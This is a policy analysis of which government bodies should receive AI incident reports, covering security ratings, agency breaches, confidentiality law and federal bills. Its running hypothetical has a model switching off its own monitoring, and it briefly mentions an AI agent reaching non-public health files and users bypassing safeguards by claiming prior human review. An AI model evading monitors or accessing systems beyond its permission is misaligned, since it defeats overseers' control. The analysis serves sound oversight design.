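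The defenses that protect model weights work less well for incident reports. A frontier model's weights fill an enormous file, so a developer can make theft much harder by limiting how much data leaves its network. An incident report may be only two pages long, and a dishonest employee can photograph or remember it. People also have to read a report for it to be useful, while weights can be used without anyone looking at them. An agency therefore has to rely more on choosing and monitoring the people who read the reports, and less on technical barriers.

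Time works differently too. Stolen weights stay useful until better models replace them, not just until the developer repairs a flaw.

With those adjustments, one can assign levels to Halden's reports. A report on a three-year-old near miss with a known fix would interest a journalist or a bored employee, so level 2 might be enough. This spring's report on Corvid 4, which names Halden, could interest a competitor or a criminal who wants to manipulate the company, which suggests level 3. A report that explains how someone nearly stole Corvid 4's weights belongs at level 4 or 5 while the weakness remains open, because a reader might use it to steal them. Detailed evidence that a model can help design pathogens also belongs at level 4 or 5. These levels are judgments, and a developer would probably argue for higher ones than an agency that has to pay for the security.

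State attackers are a realistic concern. A U.S. Senate committee report on federal cybersecurity cites a 2023 campaign in which Chinese hackers targeted the Secretary of Commerce. The US AI Safety Institute, which Kolt and colleagues put first among American candidates to receive reports, was part of the Commerce Department.

A thief will also prefer whichever copy is easiest to steal. If Halden guards its own account of an incident at level 4 and sends it to an agency at level 2, the account has only level 2 protection. The agency could raise its security to Halden's level, but that could take years. Alternatively, it could hold a brief report and send an official to read the sensitive attachments at Halden's offices. This keeps the number of copies down but lets Halden control what the official sees and for how long. The researchers who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face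 had this problem with OpenAI.

The collection may need a higher level of protection than any report in it. An attacker with three years of attributed reports could learn which developers are slowest to fix problems and what their monitoring tends to miss, whereas a report of a single near miss would cover only one company on one day.

### How federal agencies set and check their defenses

US federal agencies already follow a routine for securing information under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). They first use FIPS 199, a standard that NIST issued in 2004, to rate the harm that would result if the information lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The impact is low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

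An official might rate Halden's report moderate for confidentiality, because a leak would hurt the company and help some attackers. She might also rate it moderate for integrity, and low for availability, since the agency can usually wait a day for it. Under a companion rule, a system takes the highest rating of anything in it, so a system holding reports like this one would be rated moderate. A single attachment on pathogen design would raise the whole system to high. That gives the agency a reason to keep its few dangerous files in a separate system, where it can afford much stricter controls.

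The rating determines which controls the agency starts from. NIST's catalog, SP 800-53, sorts controls into 20 families, including access control, audit logs, personnel security and supply-chain risk. The starting set has roughly 150 controls and enhancements at the low level, 290 at moderate and 370 at high. Agencies then adjust the set to their circumstances, including who is likely to attack the system. Before the system goes into use, a senior official has to accept the remaining risk in a written authorization to operate.

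After that, the agency is supposed to monitor the system continuously. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) looked at the federal program that supplies tools for this. Of the 23 large civilian agencies it surveyed, 22 said the program had helped reduce their exposure to attack. But 21 had not fully implemented its network security and data protection capabilities, which are two of the program's four areas and probably the most important to a developer whose report is stored in the system.

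The independent check comes once a year. An agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor, tests a representative subset of its systems and judges the security program as a whole. The law covers systems that contractors run for the agency too. CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024), from the council to which the inspectors general belong, describes the five maturity levels they use:

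1. Ad hoc: the agency improvises.
2. Defined: it has written its procedures down but doesn't follow them consistently.
3. Consistently implemented: it follows them as standard practice.
4. Managed and measurable: it measures whether they work.
5. Optimized: it keeps improving them and automates much of the monitoring.

OMB treats level 4 as effective. For fiscal year 2025, inspectors applied 20 core and five supplemental measures across ten areas (EPA OIG, 2026).

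Inspectors used to rate an area at whichever level occurred most often among its scores. In an example from CIGIE, an agency scores level 2 on three questions and level 4 on the other four, so it rates level 4 for the area. Since 2023 inspectors have averaged the scores instead, which would give the same agency about 3.1. An agency's rating could therefore fall because of the new method, even if nothing at the agency had changed.

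Inspectors may also depart from the numbers if they give a reason. CIGIE says that a small agency with a narrow mission might justify a rating below level 4, while a large intelligence agency might accept nothing under level 5. This flexibility seems sensible for budgets in general, but it could go badly wrong for AI incident reports. An office of 15 people that only collects these reports would have a narrow mission and simple systems, but it would hold files that a foreign government might spend millions to get, so it should not face a lower security standard because it is small.

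FISMA evaluations don't cover every plausible recipient. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) excludes national security systems, which may be where the most sensitive reports would go. FISMA also generally doesn't govern state offices, so California's Office of Emergency Services could not show Halden a rating of "effective". The state could commission a similar evaluation using the same method.

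### How agencies have scored

In fiscal year 2023, inspectors general rated 51 of 84 federal agencies (about 61%) effective at information security. Only eight of the 24 largest agencies were rated effective, compared with 43 of the 60 smaller ones.

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) suggests that large departments struggle with information security because each of their many bureaus has to apply the same controls. This is a reason to give AI incident reports to a small body, though inspectors' freedom to judge small agencies more leniently may explain part of the gap between large and small agencies.

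Agencies do much better on OMB's assessment than on their inspectors general's. OMB scores the large civilian agencies out of 100 on data they submit themselves, and in 2023 the average was 87, with 12 of the 23 above 90. OMB gives points for specific tools and practices, such as encryption and multi-factor login, while the inspectors general assess how well the whole program works. A recipient body could therefore truthfully quote Halden a score of 90 in the same year that its inspector general failed it. Anyone who sets a security criterion should say which assessment it relies on.

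More recent results for single agencies show a similar spread. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another candidate that Kolt and colleagues name, had an effective program in 2024, according to FTC OIG's *FY 2024 FTC FISMA Report* (2024). Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the council, a small federal body, for the twelve months to March 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), by contrast, failed in 2025 for the sixth year running. HHS OIG reports that the department had not reached level 4 in any of the six broad functions auditors examined.

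A single grade can also be misleading about an agency's strengths. FedScoop reported that in 2025 the Small Business Administration earned the top level for incident response but only level 2 in six other areas, including control over who can log in. It might handle a breach very competently and still be a poor choice for storing confidential information.

Ratings are also published late. The Department of Veterans Affairs essentially failed its evaluation for fiscal year 2025. The report came out on July 27, 2026, ten months after that year ended. According to MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees*, the department says the audit did not fully reflect the current state of its program. Whether or not the department is right, a rule based on the previous year's rating would sometimes exclude agencies that had improved and admit some that had got worse.

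The larger gap in the system is that a bad grade has few consequences. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American schemes that make organizations meet security standards. It concludes that such schemes need an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify them, and enforcement. The paper is about AI developers, but the list applies just as well to agencies. FISMA has detailed requirements and regular verification, but its enforcement is much weaker. A failing grade doesn't by itself stop an agency from collecting sensitive information. HHS, for example, has continued to handle health data through all six of its failures.

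### What breaches show about official standing

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal employment, is the standard example of an agency that failed to protect its data despite clear warnings. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records on 4.2 million people and background-investigation data on 21.5 million. The background files held what applicants for sensitive jobs had told the government about their debts, drug use and foreign contacts.

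OPM's inspector general had criticized the agency's security for years. In November 2014 he reported that 11 OPM systems lacked a valid authorization to operate, and he recommended that the agency consider shutting such systems down. In the same audit he softened his criticism of OPM's security management because the agency planned to reorganize. By then the intruders had already copied the background files. According to a 2016 staff report from the House oversight committee, they had got in with a contractor's login details.

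OPM would have failed a test for recipients, since its shortcomings were on the public record. But nobody could easily have sent the files elsewhere, because running background checks was OPM's job. A compulsory reporting law can create the same problem for AI if it names one recipient and doesn't say what happens if that body fails the test.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a harder case because it was breached despite its high standing in security. It leads the work on the binding security directives that other civilian agencies must obey. In January 2024, an intruder exploited a flaw in Ivanti remote-access equipment to get into the online tool that chemical plants had used to submit security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA had issued an emergency directive about Ivanti products only days earlier.

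CISA later said that the data was encrypted and that it had found no evidence of theft, though it couldn't rule out access. Encryption appears to have protected the data after the outer defenses failed. But the tool still held plans that companies had submitted under the chemical-security program, whose legal authority Congress had let lapse in July 2023. With a firm deletion date, some of those plans might have been removed before the intrusion.

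The closest parallel to AI incident reporting is probably the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. In February 2025 it disclosed that someone had gained access to its email. In April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident and that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had access to some 150,000 messages and had been reading the mail of about 100 officials since mid-2023, so the breach went undisclosed for well over a year.

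As a regulator, the OCC had a clear legal right to see banks' secrets, but that right doesn't depend on passing a security test. Even a good security grade for the Treasury as a whole would not have shown that the OCC's email was secure, because an evaluation that samples a department's systems may include little evidence about any one bureau.

According to Bloomberg, JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by limiting what they sent the OCC electronically. Although they had a legal duty to report, the banks evidently had some leverage over the OCC, because they could change the form and detail of what they supplied while remaining under its supervision. A frontier developer that distrusted an agency could do the same by filing the shortest notice the statute allows and offering to explain the rest in person. An agency with poor security can therefore receive less information even when reporting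 is compulsory.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian federal agencies are subject to a policy called the Essential Eight, which defines maturity levels by the skill of the attackers an agency should resist, much as RAND does. Agencies are supposed to reach level two of three. For a developer, this requirement is weaker evidence of a portal's security than a test of the portal itself, because it only sets out what the agency should have done.

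The Medicare case adds AI models to the list of attackers. An agency that holds reports about OpenAI's models would have to keep those same models out. An AI agent might open the files by accident during an unrelated task. Worse, a model trying to avoid its monitors could learn a lot from a database of how developers caught earlier models. RAND's scale rates attackers by people and money, so it may need revision if a single developer can run hundreds of capable agents cheaply.

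### What each extra recipient adds

Each body that receives the full report holds another copy that could be stolen. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, breaches are independent, and any breach exposes the report. With three recipients, the chance that at least one exposes the report within a year is about 6%. With ten, it is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If those ten keep the report for five years, the chance rises to about 64%, which is another reason to delete reports.

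The 2% is a plausible guess, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Agencies reported 11 major incidents in fiscal year 2023, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). If each had struck a different one of the 84 agencies that inspectors rated, about 13% of those agencies would have had one. The rate for a small, separate system for AI reports should be lower, because a major incident can happen anywhere in a department and most would never affect that system.

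The assumption that agencies' security failures are independent is more doubtful, because federal agencies buy the same software and hire the same contractors. In the SolarWinds attack, as CIGIE recounts, Russian intelligence planted malicious code in a network-monitoring product, and agencies that used it downloaded the code themselves. A compromised product like this can expose several recipients at once.

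If each recipient's total risk of a breach stays at 2%, shared weaknesses make it less likely that at least one of the ten will be breached. That chance would be 2% if all ten always failed together and 20% if their failures never overlapped. If half of each body's risk came from shared software that would expose all ten, and the other half were its own, the chance would be 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. The lower chance helps because the first theft of a secret causes most of the harm. But a shared flaw would also make the agencies lose their systems together, and nobody might be left with a working copy of the reports.

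The calculation also treats all recipients as equally secure, and the inspectors general's results show that they are not. If nine careful bodies each have a 0.5% yearly risk of a breach and one careless body has a 15% risk, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 19%, almost the same as for ten bodies at 2% each. Removing the careless body lowers that chance to about 4%, while removing one of the careful bodies barely changes it.

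An escrow holder for developers' names also counts as a recipient. Security is a concern even with a court, which might seem a natural choice. MeriTalk's *Tracking Federal Cybersecurity Highlights From 2025* notes that attacks on the federal courts' electronic filing system escalated that year.

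## Legal confidentiality, limits on use and onward sharing

Public-records laws give almost anyone a right to read government documents, and security measures only stop people who have no such right.

Good security doesn't keep a report confidential if the law requires the office holding it to release it. Suppose Halden Labs files its report on Corvid 4 with a state office that nobody can hack and whose staff never gossip, but state law obliges the office to give a copy of any document it holds to anyone who asks. A competitor could request the report the next day and have it, with Halden's name on it, by the end of the month. Legal confidentiality isn't enough without security either. If the law forbids a second office to show the report to anyone, but the office keeps its files on a server it hasn't updated in years, a competitor that obeys the law can't get the report, but a thief can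 still steal it.

An inspector who tested only computers would approve the first office, and a lawyer who read only statutes would approve the second. Legal confidentiality, the lawyer's half of the problem, consists of the rules that forbid a body to disclose what it holds or excuse it from having to. Three terms recur in the laws and bills on AI incidents:

- A public-records exemption releases a body from the duty to hand over certain documents on request. It usually leaves the body free to publish them anyway.
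- A use restriction limits what a body may do with a report that it lawfully holds. A common example is a rule that a regulator may not fine a company on the basis of the company's own report.
- Onward sharing means passing a report from the body that first received it to another body, which may have different computers, different staff and a different public-records law.

### California's duty to weigh risks

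The reporting section of SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, contains one express security duty, which covers reports "related to internal use of frontier models". The Office of Emergency Services must do whatever is necessary to limit access to staff who need the information, and must protect the reports from intruders.

It isn't clear whether this duty covers incident reports. It appears in a passage about the summaries that large developers submit of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Corvid 4 was on an internal job when it switched off its monitoring, and Halden would have to state that in its incident report. The report is therefore literally "related to internal use", which would mean the office must restrict it. In context, though, the duty may cover only the risk summaries. If Corvid 4 had misbehaved while working for a customer, the duty wouldn't apply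 under either reading. That would be strange, because outsiders can more easily exploit a weakness in a model they can use.

The exemption from the California Public Records Act is broader, covering incident reports, internal-use risk assessments and reports from whistleblowers at the developers. But it applies to a report "submitted to" the office, so it may not cover the notes and emails an official creates when following up, though other exemptions may protect them. The statute lets a developer file an amended report when it discovers new facts, so Halden could put its later findings there instead of in an email.

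California's rule on onward sharing matters most for Kolt and colleagues' proposal. The office or the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

A careful official would therefore ask how the next body stores its files, since a leak is one of the most likely ways for such risks to cause harm. But the official could strongly consider that question and still send Halden's report to a careless office. The section sets no security standard for the next recipient, and it doesn't require the sender to write down reasons or notify the developer. The word "appropriate" limits the choice of state agencies but not federal ones. The list of risks doesn't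 include reputation, so nothing directs the official to consider removing Halden's name.

The legal protection may also weaken when the report passes from California to a federal agency. California can exempt a report from its own public-records law, but a federal agency has to follow the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Halden would then have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a particular near miss counts as confidential commercial information.

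California's list of documents that officials may pass on does not include the internal-use risk summaries. It is therefore least clear whether officials may pass on these summaries, although the state's clearest security duty applies to them.

The first anonymized annual report to the legislature and the governor is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute sets no minimum number of incidents, so if the office reviewed only one report in a year, the aggregated information would describe a single company. The office may also send the legislature and the governor full reports, so they receive anonymized information only by default.

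California may also stop receiving reports. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule, even if that rule sends nothing to California. The conditions for designation concern what developers must report and whether the rule aims at catastrophic risk. None requires the office to check how well the federal recipient would protect the reports.

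### New York, Illinois and the European Union

A developer that operates across the United States may deal with very different kinds of offices. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That department regulates banks and insurers, so it has long experience of keeping companies' secrets and fining companies. The California office that receives incident reports mainly handles disasters. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which will give outsiders another reason to examine how developers handle incidents.

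The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts more extensive duties on recipients. Under the first four paragraphs of Article 78, the authorities that apply the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets. They may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and must delete it once they no longer need it. Neither California's reporting section nor the two federal bills below require recipients to delete incident reports.

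These duties also bind a second authority that receives information in order to apply the Act. But the article leaves existing duties to exchange information and issue warnings intact. It also doesn't require anyone to test an authority's security before the data arrives, so a European regulator with a weak network would still receive the reports, even though it would be breaking the law.

### Protections that travel with the report

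The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted in June, would require incident reports to go to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Halden's incident would fall more clearly under this bill than under SB 53, because the bill covers a model that gains unauthorized access to systems or privileges, or circumvents safeguards, even if nobody is hurt.

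The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to establish procedures that "appropriately protect" sensitive information from unauthorized disclosure. The bill leaves the content of those procedures to the Secretary but is much more specific about legal confidentiality. It would exempt submitted information from FOIA and prevent state and local public-records laws from forcing its release. Submitting a report also wouldn't waive a developer's trade-secret protection or the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.

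The use restriction would bar anyone from using the report, or anything the developer created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

There would be three exceptions. Agencies could still use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. And the developer would still be liable for the incident if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

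The first exception is hard to reconcile with the ban on regulating. Suppose Commerce reads ten reports of models switching off their monitors and wants every developer to run monitoring software that models can't reach. The exception allows this because it would prevent a risk to the public, but the requirement would also regulate the ten companies that reported, which the bill forbids. The exception probably takes precedence, since the drafters wrote that nothing in the restrictions may limit such use, but a developer's lawyers could still argue that the ban applies.

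The Secretary could pass information to other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The receiving agency would be subject to the same protections and use restrictions as Commerce. The bill uses the definition of "agency" from federal administrative law, which covers federal bodies, so this provision wouldn't let Commerce send Halden's report to a state office. Congress gets separate notices.

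This fixes the problem with California's exemption, which may stop at the state's border, but it doesn't replace a check on the receiving agency's security. If Commerce sends Halden's report to an agency with an intruder in its email, as the bank regulator OCC had for well over a year, the intruder could read the report even though the agency is legally bound to keep it confidential. That legal duty can take effect as soon as the report arrives, but an agency with poor security may need years to improve it. The Secretary could refuse to share reports until an agency shows that its systems are secure enough, but the bill doesn't require this.

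### State attorneys general under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a new federal recipient for incident reports, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would usually have 72 hours to report. The bill copies California's need-to-know duty almost word for word, but removes the doubt about its scope by applying it to incident reports as well as risk assessments, whether or not the model was in internal use.

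The bill exempts from FOIA the assessments of private verifiers, whom the Under Secretary would license, but it has no such exemption for incident reports. The exemption covers only material submitted under the section on verification, and incident reports come under another section. Developers would file these reports through a "confidential" channel, but Commerce would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions to keep them secret.

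State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and the bill doesn't require them to meet any security condition. The Under Secretary "may" write rules on how they opt in, including rules for "secure transmission" of the reports, but doesn't have to. Secure transmission protects a report only until it arrives. The need-to-know duty applies to the Under Secretary and doesn't mention the attorneys general. The bill also doesn't override state public-records laws, so the same report might be easier to obtain in one state than in another.

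Other parts of the bill restrict recipients more tightly. A developer may require the private firm that audits its safety framework to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. The attorneys general receive only a redacted version of that audit. But the bill does not provide for redacting the incident reports they receive, which may describe an unrepaired weakness in more detail than an audit does.

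If all 50 states opted in, 51 offices would hold copies, including the Under Secretary's. If each office has a 2% chance of a breach per year, as guessed earlier, and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one office exposes the report within a year is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵¹). The earlier caveats about shared software and uneven security also apply. However, many attorneys general might not opt in.

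They would have a reason to, however, because an attorney general who opts in may also sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would have to comply with their own published safety frameworks, and an incident report might show that one of them hadn't. If Halden's framework promised that no model could switch off its own monitoring, its report on Corvid 4 could be used as evidence in a case against it. The bill doesn't restrict using reports this way.

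The bill may change before anyone votes on it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July and referred to two House committees the same day. In September, Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By late November, after an election that gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte and that the new version would expand incident reporting.

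Rep. Trahan's revision would also affect who receives reports. The July text would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from her office confirms that this was aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's emergency office would probably have lost its compulsory reports, although the state's attorney general could have opted in to the federal ones. Under the outline Trahan released on 19 November, state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. If the revision passes, a developer might have to report one incident to Commerce and to several states, which would create more copies of the report.

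A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, including Moran's, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

The table compares California's law with the two federal bills as their sponsors first wrote them.

| | SB 53 | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in December 2026 | Law | Bill, text of June 2026 | Bill, under revision |
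| First recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Security duty | Need-to-know access for reports related to internal use | Procedures against unauthorized disclosure, within 180 days | Need-to-know access for all incident reports |
| Exemption from disclosure | California's public-records law | FOIA and all state and local public-records laws | None specific to incident reports |
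| Permitted uses | No restriction | Preventing harm and enforcing the reporting duty, but no other regulation or punishment of the developer | No restriction |
| Test for onward sharing | Sender must "strongly consider" four kinds of risk | "Where appropriate"; the protections follow the report | None for state attorneys general who opt in |

Kolt and colleagues proposed that a body should have to demonstrate reliable information security before it sees a developer's name, but none of these texts includes that condition.

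### Whether to bar enforcement

Of the three, only Moran's bill would stop agencies from punishing a developer on the basis of its own report. The usual argument for such a bar is that it encourages candor. That argument still applies when reporting is mandatory, because the law can more easily make a company file a report than make it write candidly. Halden could satisfy a legal duty with four uninformative sentences. It could also look less hard for problems, because under Moran's bill a developer must report only once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened.

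How much the bar would increase candor is uncertain, since the best evidence so far is the survey of physicians that Wei and Heim cite.

The objection is that the bar may shield misconduct. Suppose Halden's engineers had warned their managers twice that the log files contained passwords, and the managers had refused to pay for a fix. Halden puts this in its report. An agency could use the report to make sure Corvid 4 doesn't repeat the incident, but not to fine Halden for ignoring the warnings. People harmed by the incident couldn't use the report in court either, and they might never learn it exists, because it is exempt from public-records law.

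Moran's bar is also broad. It applies in criminal cases and makes no exception for deliberate or reckless conduct. The FAA's waiver for pilots is much narrower because it covers only inadvertent violations.

Supporters of the bar can reply that it protects only the report, so anyone who learns the facts another way can still use them. If a former Halden engineer gives prosecutors the managers' emails, prosecutors can use them. If Corvid 4 had broken into another company, that company's logs would be evidence too, as Hugging Face's might have been after the July break-in. This reply is strong when there is a victim or a whistleblower, but weaker for a near miss inside Halden, which may hold all the evidence without anyone outside knowing to ask for it.

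Whether a prosecutor can use Halden's records also depends on what "independently" means. Suppose she reads Halden's report and then subpoenas the original log files. Under one interpretation, she can use the logs because they existed before the report and Halden didn't create them solely to prepare it. Under another, she can't, because she wouldn't have asked for them without the report. The bill leaves this open, so courts would have to decide.

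If courts chose the stricter reading, a developer that expected an investigation could file an unusually thorough report, then argue that everything the government found afterwards came from it. The bill allows Commerce to share reports with law enforcement agencies, but an agency that wanted to prosecute Halden might damage its case by accepting the report carelessly. It might be better off not receiving the report, or it could let one team read reports while another built cases, and keep access logs to prove that the second team never opened them.

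A narrower bar, with an exception for deliberate or reckless conduct, would address the worst examples. It would also make some reports less candid where regulators most want candor. Before filing, Halden's lawyers would have to judge whether a court might call the managers reckless, and if they thought it might, they would advise leaving the warnings out. The exception still seems worth having, because a company that knowingly ignored its own engineers is unlikely to volunteer the fact under any rule, and a complete bar would protect it in the rare case where it did.

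Any use restriction a legislature picks addresses only some of the harms developers fear. It makes reporting to a regulator with power to punish less threatening, but it can't stop a thief from using a stolen report or undo a leaked report's effect on customers.

### The case for sharing more widely

Arnold and Llerena worry less about the risk of adding recipients than about reports that never reach anyone who can act on them. They argue that information is only as valuable as the actions it informs. If a report stays in a state agency with limited authority, society gets little benefit from the effort of producing it. Most of that effort is over once the report exists, so governments should share it with the policymakers who most need it, as long as they can keep it confidential.

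California's office is a fairly good example of a recipient with limited authority. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior and will need specialist expertise to evaluate incidents. If Halden's report shows that Corvid 4 is getting better at evading its monitors, the office can read the report, file it and include it in the annual total, but someone else would have to address the problem.

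Arnold and Llerena think the federal government will often be best placed to act when national security or loss of control is at stake, because states lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. They therefore find it confusing that some state laws, such as Illinois's, restrict the sharing of what states learn from assessments of how developers use models internally. These assessments may contain the earliest warnings, because developers often use models before anyone else can.

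The restrictions protect details of unreleased models that competitors and foreign governments would want, and developers may write fuller assessments if they know the documents will stay in one office. But early warnings are of little use to a state that can neither act on them nor pass them on. If secrecy is the concern, the state could allow sharing with a few federal bodies that have shown they can protect the documents.

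Arnold and Llerena claim that most of the burden of reporting is over once the information exists. This is true of the work of producing a report, but each additional copy raises the risk of a leak. Their confidentiality condition is meant to address that risk, but they don't explain how a government would know that a recipient meets it. The vetting that Kolt and colleagues propose would give governments a way to check, so Arnold and Llerena's argument supports that proposal more than it competes with it. Only bodies that passed the test would receive reports, and Arnold and Llerena give a reason to share freely with all of them.

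Some useful sharing doesn't need the developer's name, such as a warning about a flaw in software that several developers use. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mention anonymized information only in connection with annual totals, and Moran's bill doesn't mention it at all. An official could remove Halden's name before passing on an individual report, but none of the three texts specifies when to do so. Legislators could easily require officials to remove the name before sharing a report unless the receiving body needs it for a stated purpose.

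When the next body does need the name, a rough test is whether the chance that it will prevent further harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, is greater than the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm a leak would do. If a federal agency has a 2% chance of leaking Halden's report and a 10% chance of using it to prevent a repeat, sharing makes sense unless a leak would be more than five times as bad as the repeat. If an equally secure office has only a 0.1% chance of preventing a repeat, sharing makes sense only if a leak would be less than a twentieth as bad as the repeat.

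## Technical competence, capacity to act and independence

The case for sending a report to an office depends on how likely that office is to prevent further harm. It may fail because its staff don't understand the report, lack the means to deal with the problem, or would rather leave it alone. To address these failures, Kolt and colleagues also want government recipients to have technical competence, governance capacity and independence.

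### Technical competence

Suppose Halden Labs attaches the log of Corvid 4's job to its incident report. A log like this, which developers also keep when they evaluate a model, records the instructions the model received, the text it wrote and the commands it ran. This one shows that the monitoring software had been using most of the machine's memory, and that the job had slowed almost to a stop just before Corvid 4 switched the software off.

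An official with no background in AI might conclude that the model had fixed a slow computer, while a competent analyst would see that it might also have been evading oversight. She would ask Halden to rerun the job with plenty of spare memory. If Corvid 4 then leaves the monitor alone, the job is probably badly designed, but if it switches the monitor off again, the problem is much more serious. She would also ask which other records cover the 40 minutes when the monitor recorded nothing.

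A body is technically competent if the people it can call on in time can understand the evidence in an incident report, judge how serious the incident is about as well as outside specialists would, and ask questions whose answers would change what the body does next. These people needn't all be employees. An office with one good generalist and a biosecurity laboratory on call may handle a report about pathogens better than an office with ten software engineers, although the laboratory would then also receive the report, and its security would need checking too.

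Past work is better evidence of competence than qualifications, and the US government's main testing body has a fairly good record. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the body had completed more than 40 model assessments by May, some on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Its work with Anthropic revealed that users could get past the company's safeguards by, for example, claiming that a human had already reviewed something, and Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses.

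Testing a model and assessing an incident require somewhat different skills. A tester chooses the questions and can repeat them, while an incident analyst starts from someone else's account, which may leave out the most important part.

A direct test would give a recipient body's staff invented incident reports. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, already runs a related exercise, a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting (In-Q-Tel, 2026). A test for recipient bodies would also need to be scored.

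To test an office's technical competence, outside experts could write 20 incident reports and agree beforehand on which four are serious. The office's analysts would have a day to read them and could escalate only four, since a real office can't investigate everything. An analyst choosing at random would find at least three of the serious ones only about 1.3% of the time (65 of the 4,845 possible choices), so three would be a reasonable pass mark. The analysts would also write the first question they would ask the developer about each report they escalate, and the experts would grade the questions without knowing which office wrote them.

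The test has some weaknesses. A report can be included only if the experts agree on how serious it is, which excludes the ambiguous cases where judgment matters most. Kolt and colleagues want outside experts to have deep knowledge of a relevant field and a "security mindset", the ability and inclination to spot weaknesses. Examiners need both, but many of the best-qualified ones also work for the companies that would file the real reports. The test should let analysts use AI models if they would use them at work, but using them at work might send Halden's real reports through a competitor's model.

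A data-protection authority in a small European country might lack only technical competence. EU law protects its independence, and it can inspect and fine companies. Its security may also be excellent, but it may have nobody who can tell from Corvid 4's log whether the model was evading oversight.

### Capacity to act

A body has the capacity to act if it has the legal power to find out more and require changes, enough people available to use that power, and a procedure they have practiced.

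Some offices can only ask a developer questions, while others have the legal power to demand documents, order a repair or take a model off the market. An office that can only ask depends on Halden's goodwill, and Halden may stop cooperating when the answers become embarrassing. But the power to investigate can be useful even without the power to regulate. Wei and Heim note that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone. They think this has made its process more collaborative, and companies take part because doing so gives them access to information about the accident.

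Staffing matters because incidents can happen at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst at a desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five with holidays and illness. If each costs $250,000 a year, five cost $1.25 million. Having an analyst on call overnight is much cheaper, and may be enough for a system that receives a dozen reports a year.

The procedure should specify who decides what, and when. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a hotline with trained staff, an AI emergency response unit, written plans with triggers, regular drills and a clearer division of work between agencies. In one of its scenarios, employees are worried about their company's new model but don't know whom in government to contact.

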